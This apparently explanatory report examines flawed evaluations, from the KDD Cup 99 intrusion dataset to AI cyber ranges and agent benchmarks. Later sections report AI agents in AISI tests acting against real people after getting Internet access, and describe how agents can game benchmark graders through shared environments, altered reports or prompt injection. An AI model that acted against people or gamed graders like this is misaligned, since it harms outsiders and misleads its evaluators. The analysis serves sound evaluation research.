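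Axelsson used an imaginary site with a few dozen users, a million log entries a day and two intrusions a day that each touch ten entries, so the base rate of intrusion entries is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000, only two out of three alarms would be real. The Lincoln team had worried about the number of false alarms, but Axelsson believed that if too few alarms were real, the person in charge would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to check. He notes that security people have long advised anyone trying to beat an electronic alarm to do it in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

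The base rate in this example is a guess, and Axelsson called for real measurements. A site that counted whole sessions instead of log entries would get a different number. During a flooding attack, most of the traffic on a network is hostile, but such an attack is obvious without an anomaly detector. The conclusion would hold even if the guess were far off. If attacks were ten times as common as in the last row of the table, about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

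The KDD test set is also too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is low enough for deployment. Suppose a detector raised no false alarms on the 60,591 normal test records. Even if those records were independent of each other, this would show with 95% confidence only that the true false alarm rate was below about 1 in 20,000. If 1 in 100,000 records were an attack, five out of six alarms could still be false at that rate.

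Reporting results only for attacks can also hide a high false alarm rate. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, give the example of a test with 10,000 attack records and 100 normal ones. A detector that wrongly flags half of the normal records can still catch 99% of the attacks and be right in 99% of its alarms. Catillo and colleagues note that many papers report only these two figures.

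### Why operators did not use anomaly detectors

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who worked on intrusion detection for a large research network in Berkeley, wrote the best-known account of the gap between research and use. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), they noted that machine learning had succeeded commercially in fields such as product recommendation and spam filtering, but that operators of real networks rarely used it to detect intrusions. They looked for what made intrusion detection different.

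One difference is how much harm errors do. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending a book that a customer does not want. In intrusion detection, an analyst has to spend time on every false alarm, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. With a spam filter, losing a legitimate message may matter, but letting junk through rarely does. An intrusion detector has to avoid both kinds of error, and the low base rate of attacks makes false alarms very numerous.

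Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap". An anomaly detector flags activity that differs from what it learned, while the operator wants to know whether the activity is harmful. What counts as a violation often depends on local policy. For example, file sharing that one organisation forbids may be normal at a university. If an alarm tells an operator only that a machine's web traffic did not match its profile, the operator must still do nearly all the work of finding out whether the traffic is harmful.

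Traffic also varies far more than newcomers expect. Even within one network, the volume, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change greatly over short periods, so it is hard to learn a stable pattern of normal traffic. Averaging over longer periods helps, but it also hides small attacks. Machine learning is also better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after seeing only normal traffic.

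Poor evaluation made these problems worse. Sommer and Paxson noted that privacy concerns kept researchers from getting good traffic data, and they considered the DARPA and KDD data no longer adequate for studies. They wanted researchers to find out why a detector works and where it fails, which a detection rate alone does not show.

Of these causes, only the last involves the dataset. If Lincoln Laboratory had simulated its air base perfectly, operators would still have faced expensive errors, alarms without explanations and traffic that changed from week to week. KDD Cup 99 played a smaller part by making these difficulties easy to miss for people who had never run a network. Its data was 80% attacks, with few break-ins and no addresses or times to help interpret an alarm, and researchers could earn high scores by working on other problems.

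Later experience points the same way. Catillo and colleagues wrote in 2023, when researchers mostly used newer datasets, that academic proposals seemed to find little or no adoption in production networks, so a new dataset had not closed the gap between high scores and deployment. This evidence is limited because the newer datasets share several of the old faults, and the effect of a good dataset is still unknown. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Neither Catillo and colleagues nor Tavallaee and colleagues counted deployed systems, and their remarks about adoption are the judgement of people who know the field.

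### Three requests in 2007

In the letter, Brugger asked researchers to stop using KDD Cup 99. Brugger also asked the KDD Cup and the University of California, Irvine (UCI), which hosts the data, to put a warning on their web pages, and asked reviewers to mark down or reject papers whose results came only from this dataset.

Network security reviewers were already strict. Several researchers told Brugger that they would reject a paper based only on the DARPA data. Brugger had run into this after using the data to test the signature detector Snort. Brugger thought the attacks were still useful for checking what Snort could catch and that only the false alarm results were meaningless, but one conference reviewer replied that the work might have had some value five years earlier. The people still using KDD Cup 99 were mostly data-mining researchers, who published elsewhere, with different reviewers.

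UCI's pages for the dataset still had no warning in spring 2026. The original page in the UCI KDD Archive, where Stolfo and colleagues' data first appeared, is marked as last changed on 28 October 1999. The current page, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, credits Stolfo and colleagues and offers a licence and a Python command for downloading the data. Its maintainers have clearly modernised it since Brugger wrote, but they mention neither the duplicates nor any published criticism.

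Some users do see a caveat because they get the data through scikit-learn, a popular Python library that can fetch it with one command. The documentation for *sklearn.datasets.fetch_kddcup99* describes the data as artificial and calls the 80.1% share of attack records "unrealistic in real world", but it does not mention that most of those records are copies.

Researchers also kept using the dataset. *Hyperparameter Tuning-Based Optimized Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), published 18 years after the letter, uses the original KDD Cup 99 and calls it "a widely accepted benchmark", mentioning criticisms such as redundancy only in passing.

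### Why researchers stayed

In 2007, researchers had a good excuse for still using KDD Cup 99. Brugger thought they did so "for lack of anything better", and Tavallaee and colleagues gave the shortage of public datasets as their reason for repairing it instead of dropping it. According to Al Tobi and Duncan, alternatives began to appear only around 2012.

A shortage of alternatives no longer justifies relying on KDD Cup 99. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), a review of recent research, notes that more than 80 intrusion datasets now exist. The papers it covers use only a few of them, and NSL-KDD, the repaired version of KDD Cup 99, is among the three most common.

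The remaining reason to use the data is that researchers want to compare new methods with earlier ones, which have KDD scores. *Jev-IDS* (October 2026) acknowledges that NSL-KDD does not reflect current traffic but uses it because it allows "direct comparison with a broad body of prior work". The test set also contains attack types that do not occur in the training set, which suits a study of how detectors cope with new attacks. *Jev-IDS* treats the data as a controlled exercise and makes no claim about working networks, so the choice is reasonable.

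However, published results on KDD Cup 99 are less comparable than they seem. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, by Engen, Vincent and Phalp, is about disagreements between results obtained on the same data. Tavallaee and colleagues found one reason for them. Some researchers tested on samples of the training set and others on samples of the test set, and they all drew their own random samples because the full data was too large to handle comfortably. Al Tobi and Duncan also cite a paper that calls its data NSL-KDD, although its references indicate that it used the original KDD Cup 99 data. Scores of 97% and 99% in different papers may therefore come from different tests.

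Convenience probably matters as much as any of these arguments. Catillo and colleagues point to the pressure to publish and the appeal of data that is ready for machine learning. A researcher who knows nothing about networks can get a score from a table with 41 columns and a label in a few lines of code.

### What the repaired version left unfixed

Tavallaee and colleagues built NSL-KDD by removing duplicate records and then sampling the rest by difficulty. They grouped the distinct records by how many of the 21 classifiers had labelled them correctly. The larger a group was, the smaller the fraction they kept. They kept 585 of the 589 hardest test records, but only 10,694 of the 64,468 that all 21 classifiers got right. This left 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, few enough for everyone to use the whole set, and scores spread over a wider range.

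The repair makes methods easier to rank, but the mix of records in the test now depends on how often 21 untuned classifiers misclassified each record in 2009. An accuracy of 80% on this test is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on the simulated air base, still less on a real network.

NSL-KDD reuses the old records, with the same 41 features and simulated traffic from 1998. Tavallaee and colleagues wrote that the new set still had some of the problems McHugh had raised and might not represent real networks. The share of attacks also remained unrealistically high. *Jev-IDS* drew 2,000 records from the NSL-KDD test set, of which 1,126 (56%) were attacks. A detector that caught 98% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of normal records would be right in about 99% of its alarms on such a sample.

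High scores have also returned. *Detección de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automático* (2025), a Spanish-language study, reports accuracies of nearly 99% on NSL-KDD with standard tree-based methods.

*BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, handles the dataset more cautiously than most. It reports NSL-KDD results only in an appendix, for comparison with earlier work, and draws no conclusions about methods from them. The stated reason is that NSL-KDD has a single fixed test set, so each pair of methods gives only one pair of scores, and the significance test that *BARS* uses on its other data cannot give a p-value below 0.5 from one pair. An author could still compare two detectors record by record, but that would show only which does better on these records.

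### The same faults in newer datasets

Moving to a newer dataset does not by itself solve the problem. The most popular successor is CICIDS2017, which a Canadian institute produced by recording the simulated activity of 25 users on a test network. By April 2023 the paper that introduced it had more than 2,300 citations. Catillo and colleagues report that researchers used it for about five years before several studies found serious bugs in the program that turned its packets into records. They cite other work showing that its denial-of-service attacks were mostly ineffective against well-configured web servers, so a detector could score nearly 100% on attacks that would have done little harm. They also cite a finding that a classifier with a single rule does fairly well on many academic datasets, a trivial baseline that many papers would struggle to beat by much.

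The extent of the habit is harder to measure. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reviews a few intrusion datasets on Kaggle, a public data-sharing site, and argues that research using them is almost entirely incomparable and irreproducible. Because it is a position paper covering so few datasets, it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Roy and Minu (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, using CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent dataset of traffic from Internet-connected devices. Its 3.6 million records describe network flows, which are much like KDD's connections. Roy and Minu found that one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. The dataset's creators had also recorded each category on its own days, after a block of purely harmless traffic. A detector could therefore learn to recognize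 the attacking machine or the dates of the attacks, and neither would help on any other network.

Roy and Minu then trained four kinds of model on different sets of features. They scored each model by averaging its performance on attacks and its performance on harmless traffic. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 92.58% when trained only on the behaviour of the traffic, such as packet sizes and the timing between packets. Adding the date and time of each flow raised its score to 99.28%, while a simple linear model scored 90.62% with or without them. This fits the explanation, because decision trees, unlike linear models, can pick out separate blocks of days.

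Researchers often assign individual flows to training and test sets at random, which puts parts of the same recording in both. This raised the share of attacks that LightGBM found by up to 14 percentage points compared with keeping each recording entirely in one set. Splitting flows at random is the same kind of mistake as testing on a sample of the KDD training set.

The seven-point gain from timestamps could partly be luck, because each figure is an average over three random splits and the results behind the 92.58% average varied by about eight points. A neural network got worse with timestamps. The single attacking machine also mattered less than its 99.5% share suggests, since removing the address features alone changed LightGBM's score only from 88.36% to 88.07%. Performance improved only when Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and details of protocols and programs, which apparently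 tied the models to the test network. An obvious shortcut in the data should therefore be tested by experiment, because models may not rely on it.

The results for individual attacks most closely resemble those of KDD Cup 99. Using behaviour alone, LightGBM found 99.9% of the denial-of-service flows but none of the DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through ordinary-looking name lookups. The dataset contains only 1,611 flows from this attack, too few to change an overall score much.

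## Tests of AI hacking and defence skills in simulated settings

Researchers now run tests much like the 1998 one on language models, some to measure whether a model can break into computers and others whether it can help protect them. Most use an artificial target, as Lincoln Laboratory did, so they need the validation that McHugh found missing from the 1998 test.

### What stands in for a real target

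The simplest simulated test is a capture-the-flag puzzle, a small program or server in which the puzzle's author has deliberately left a weakness. Anyone who exploits it can read a hidden string, the "flag", which proves that they succeeded. Cybench, a well-known benchmark of this kind, has 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, and the solver knows in advance that there is a weakness to find.

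CyberGym tests models on 1,507 flaws that people had already found in real software, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI. The model receives a description of one flaw and has to write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if it does not also happen in the repaired version, which makes it harder to get credit for a different bug. Epoch AI still found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to work from. Because the model starts from a description, the test also leaves out the search for the flaw, which can be a large part of an attacker's work.

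Contamination gets worse every year because old flaws are public knowledge. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) expect both benchmarks to age as models train on published material about them. They compare the benchmarks to intrusion detection datasets that researchers used for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years. They date those datasets to the early 1990s, which is too early for the DARPA data, but KDD Cup 99 followed the same pattern.

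A "cyber range" is a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

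DARPA, which paid for the 1998 evaluation, took another approach in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and teams built systems that had to find and repair them without human help.

| Test | Defenders | Background activity | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | None | None outside the puzzle | Only what the puzzle's author added |
| CyberGym | None | Real code, but nobody using it | Few, since a description points to the flaw |
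| The Last Ones | None, and alarms cost nothing | AISI describes no simulated staff | AISI describes none |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Not applicable, since nobody attacks | Millions of lines of real code | Five wrong warning reports, and eight challenges with no planted flaw |

### Planted flaws and real ones

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest's database, the teams' code and the organisers' documents. They report that the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old ones, so that no model could have seen them in training. The organisers also sent out 13 warning reports like those from code-checking tools. Five were wrong, and the systems had to judge which to believe. Wrong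 submissions lowered a team's score.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws, which would have put the share found at 77%. The systems also found 18 real (unplanted) flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA (2024) had reported 22 planted flaws found and one real flaw, in the database program SQLite3. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects for the final, 12 of them with repairs. Their count is probably better because they worked from the full records, although some of these researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others are from Kudu Dynamics, which helped coordinate the reporting of real flaws.

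The 86% should be compared with a trivial baseline, and Zhang and colleagues ran one. They used an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software until something breaks. Security engineers used fuzzers long before language models. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The conditions favoured it, since they ran it only on the parts of the software that contained flaws and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded. The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed. The evidence of new ability comes from those 22, and the other 32 flaws that the systems found add little to it.

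A few of the planted flaws were backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, as in a puzzle, so a simple agent could repair them by deleting the marked code. The automatic checks on repairs were also too lenient. When Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent, 53 of its repairs passed every automatic check, but two human reviewers judged 20 of those wrong. Some only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did.

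None of these problems affects the real flaws. Nobody planted them, so systems could not have used traces of planting to find them, and the software's maintainers could check each one. In one case the maintainers had already found and repaired the same flaw independently. The 1998 evaluation could not have led to similar discoveries because Lincoln Laboratory had launched every attack itself. The 18 or 25 real flaws are evidence of external validity because they were in software that people use outside the test.

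The systems' success rate on real flaws is unknown because nobody knows how many the code contained. The organisers also supplied "harnesses", small programs that give a fuzzer a way into the code, and a maintainer of a small project might not have these, let alone the budget. However, all the challenges used OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Some projects joined it only for the contest, but in the others, a lot of ordinary fuzzing had probably already missed the real flaws.

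### Language models as log analysts

Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that tests of defence are scarcer than tests of attack. AuditBench, from *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), is one of the defence tests closest to the job the 1998 detectors had. It gives a language model a computer's audit logs, which record what each program read, wrote, ran or connected to. In one task the model decides whether an alert is about a real attack. In the others it looks for signs that an intruder has set up a way back in, moved to another machine or copied data out.

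AuditBench has 51 scenarios. Anand and colleagues made 25 of them by staging attacks and ordinary tasks on virtual machines, following a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They took the other 26 from OpTC, an older public collection of logs from DARPA.

They took more care over realism than Lincoln Laboratory did, judging by its published record. They chose the tasks from American government guidance on handling security incidents and from industry guides. The official attack times in OpTC were often seconds off from the logged events, so three researchers located each attack by hand and two then rechecked the traces. For harmless activity, they took one-minute stretches at random times from five machines that had not been attacked. They also ran Velox, a recent detector, on logs from before the first attack and used five of its false alarms as test cases. Analysts spend much of their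 time on false leads like these, and the air base that Lincoln Laboratory simulated had few.

The 25 new scenarios are less convincing. Nobody used the machines for anything else while an attack or a harmless task was running, so the logs contain little unrelated activity. Anand and colleagues concede that their harmless scenarios may not cover everything that happens in practice, and none of their attackers tries to fool a language model.

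The table shows this difference in the scores on the alert task. Anand and colleagues split the logs into chunks of 400 lines and counted each harmless chunk that a model labelled an attack.

| Model | New scenarios: attacks found | New scenarios: harmless chunks flagged | OpTC: attacks found | OpTC: harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 |
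| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 |

All five models caught every OpTC attack, but so would a program that flags everything, and the two Gemini models flagged nearly everything. Llama 4 Maverick had a perfect score on the new scenarios but flagged 17% of the harmless OpTC chunks. If its true false-alarm rate had been 17% on both sets, it would have had about a 2% chance of flagging none of 21 independent harmless chunks. The chunks are not quite independent, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

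Even GPT-5 raised 12 false alarms on the 145 harmless chunks. Those chunks cover only 400 seconds of logs, so it raised one false alarm for every 33 seconds of a machine's activity. A security team would not run the model on every second of logs, since AuditBench assumes that a detector has already raised an alert, and a detector had done so for half of the OpTC windows. That rate is still far too high for a tool meant to reduce false alarms.

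The models did best at spotting stolen data and worst at spotting an intruder moving to another machine, where the best model found 7 of 19 cases in OpTC. Four or more models shared 19 false alarms, all from OpTC, and in 18 of these the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. GPT-5, for example, was suspicious of a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Machines used for years collect odd names like this, much as real networks collect odd packets, but a fresh virtual machine has hardly any.

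These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the later Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on logs from two earlier DARPA exercises and one other dataset. Harmless activity again caused false alarms. On the CADETS logs, the average share of alarms that were correct fell from 84% in the first exercise to 24% in the second, which was noisier.

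Real use would probably be even harder. To fit the logs into a model's input, Sun and colleagues looked up when each attack happened and kept that period plus an equally long stretch before and after it. Every input therefore contains an attack, always in the middle third of the time covered. Nothing suggests that the models used this pattern, but an analyst would not know in advance whether the logs contain an attack or when it happened.

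### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of prediction

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, claiming it was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model is a useful case because people drew conclusions from its test results and some evidence from real use followed.

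In AISI's tests, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

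In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, treating exploiting known flaws and finding unknown ones as separate abilities. It combined about 15 benchmarks of exploitation into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's own tests on real software gave consistent results.

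Epoch AI gives two reasons why some commentators had seen no gap between the two models. Several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, and scores on many of the benchmarks were so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on both Cybench and CyberGym. The gap appeared on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a described flaw into full control of a program.

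No benchmark for finding security flaws could still separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at real-world use instead. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may not be due to better models alone, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of credit for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large codebase.

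Reports from users differed too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found. That may be right, but testing a new tool on a program with almost no flaws left cannot show whether the tool is better, just as a benchmark cannot when scores are already near the maximum.

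Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them on a fixed budget. The benchmarks' predictions were correct for the skills they tested, but the wider claim, which included finding flaws, went beyond what they measured.

AISI had several leading models search its own staging environment for flaws. The environment was a working copy of its systems with the same defences, and every model found weaknesses worth repairing. This adds some support to Epoch AI's view that the ability to find flaws was already widespread. It doesn't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Measuring that would require comparing old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

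In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, covers a harder range with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no attack route planted by its builders. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures their capability rather than what a customer could get them to do. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

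A simulated network with no planted route addresses one of the oldest complaints about such tests. In 1998 an entrant could have learned which machines the testers attacked, and a planted route similarly hints to a model that a way through exists. The models in Zero Energy found routes that AISI had not deliberately put there. But stronger controls do not replace people who notice an intruder and respond. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites a March 2026 NCSC report that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. On a range where alarms have no consequences, a noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

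### Which way the errors point

An easy test of a defence makes people feel safer than they are. Someone who believed the 98% scores on KDD Cup 99 would have relied on a detector that produced more false alarms than its operators could handle. An easy test of an attacker also produces a score that is too high, but believing it leads people to take too many precautions. This may keep a useful model from people who would use it well, but it doesn't leave anyone less protected. The dangerous error in tests of attack is a low score for a model that could do serious harm.

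A low token limit is one of several things that can produce such a score. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on its shorter tasks so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the ranges, where the limit is 100 million tokens, scores were still rising when the models reached it.

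The software around a model also affects its results. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models against a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the attack. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness, a program that gives a model tools and guides its work, then closed the gap. Anyone who had judged the other 17 models safe based on the first ranking would have been wrong. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) states that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells security services and so has an interest in making this claim, but its own experiment supports it.

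A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it measures. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version solved the range within weeks. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and others ran out of disk space or memory and so missed flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have come in the top three. The contest therefore understated what the underlying models could do, even though its easier flaws inflated their results.

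Success and failure on these tests therefore deserve different weight. A model that completes The Last Ones has shown a minimum level of ability, though only against weak defences. Failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability unless the testers gave it a large budget and good tools and checked that no unrelated problem had stopped it. For a defensive tool such as a log analyst, success needs the extra checks, especially on messy logs from real machines.

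It is hard to measure how much the easy ranges overstated attackers' abilities, but events since April suggest that the overstatement did not last long. By July, a model had found new vulnerabilities by itself and broken into another company's working network. Booz Allen cites this incident as proof that AI can complete a real attack. The Zero Energy result followed in December.

Making the tests more realistic has its own dangers. AISI gave some agents Internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. A few acted against real people, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter control of Internet access and live monitoring of each evaluation by staff or software.

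## Agent benchmarks that can be passed without doing the task

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. The cyber ranges above are agent benchmarks, and others test agents on repairing software, serving customers or running experiments. People use the scores to choose models and decide whether to deploy them. On several popular agent benchmarks, though, an agent can score well, and on some nearly perfectly, without doing any of the work.

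### From instruction to score

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task in an agent benchmark to a timed exam. The agent receives written instructions and works under time and memory limits in an environment, usually a self-contained copy of a computer system with the necessary files. When the agent stops, a grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct) inspects the result. On a coding task the grader may run tests on the repaired program, and on a booking task it may compare the database with the one a correct booking would have left. Most graders check only this end state, so they give the same credit however the agent reached it.

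*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions that a benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if and only if the agent has completed the task. A failure of either condition can let an agent pass without the ability being tested. On SWE-Lancer, in which agents build software features, the agent could access the grader's tests, so it could score 100% without building anything. KernelBench, which covers code for graphics processors, tested that code on too narrow a range of inputs, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

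A benchmark can also understate an agent's ability. Thirteen of the 46 web browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, broke because the websites had changed since its release. This understated one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

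### The agent that does nothing

The simplest baseline for an agent benchmark is an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran one on tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can look things up in a database and must follow a written policy. Some airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passes it.

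The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues found the same fault in only 6% of the shop tasks, so the airline figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a separate check in which an empty run passed 5 of 115 shop tasks, or about 4%.

The GPT-4o agent may have read the rules and refused correctly, but the score does not distinguish that from an empty reply. A reader who does not know about the 38% will take 35% as a modest sign of ability, much as 90% accuracy on KDD Cup 99 looks good to a reader who does not know the score for always answering "attack".

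Errors in the airline tasks can also make a correct agent fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found such errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine tasks contradicted the written policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers measured how often 13 models would complete a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, which implies that the models almost never passed the faulty ones consistently. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it would still get 38% on the original tasks, nearly twice the models' average. These errors don't offset the advantage that the benchmark gives to agents that do very little, because they lower the scores of agents that do the job properly.

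### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Testing a benchmark with an agent that does nothing reveals only the credit its grader gives for no work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how high an agent could score by deliberately exploiting the benchmark. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, search the code for flaws, and then build an exploit and improve it until the score stops rising. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions that a model under test would have.

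Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. It produced a working exploit for every benchmark, and on nine of them the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit scored below 90% because the tasks differ so much. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which they sort into eight classes. The last column of the table counts the benchmarks whose exploit depended mainly on each class; four benchmarks are counted twice because their exploits combined two classes.

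| Class of flaw | Design fault | Benchmarks exploited mainly through it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs or interprets material that the agent wrote | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in an answer can sway a language model that grades it | 0 |
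| Weak string matching | The grader looks for certain words instead of a correct result | 1 |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the intended task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on reports that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | 0 |

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how much harm they do. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless. Isolation failures were less common than some other classes of flaw, but they tended to expose all the tasks at once.

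Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, was one of the nine benchmarks with a near-perfect exploit. According to Buchanan and colleagues, its tasks had already gone through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to exploit them before release.

BenchJack's results show what the benchmarks allow, but tested models may behave differently. BenchJack could study each benchmark's code in advance, and its only goal was a high score. The experiment with the one-byte detector had the same limitation.

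Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. A second coding agent patched each one against the exploit BenchJack had found, and BenchJack then attacked the patched version. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on these four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). After three rounds the share had dropped from near 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it was zero.

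The other six had deeper problems. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, for example, a patch can block one exploit but cannot separate the two, so the designers have to rebuild that part of the benchmark. Even where BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, a stronger agent might.

### Shortcuts in real evaluation runs

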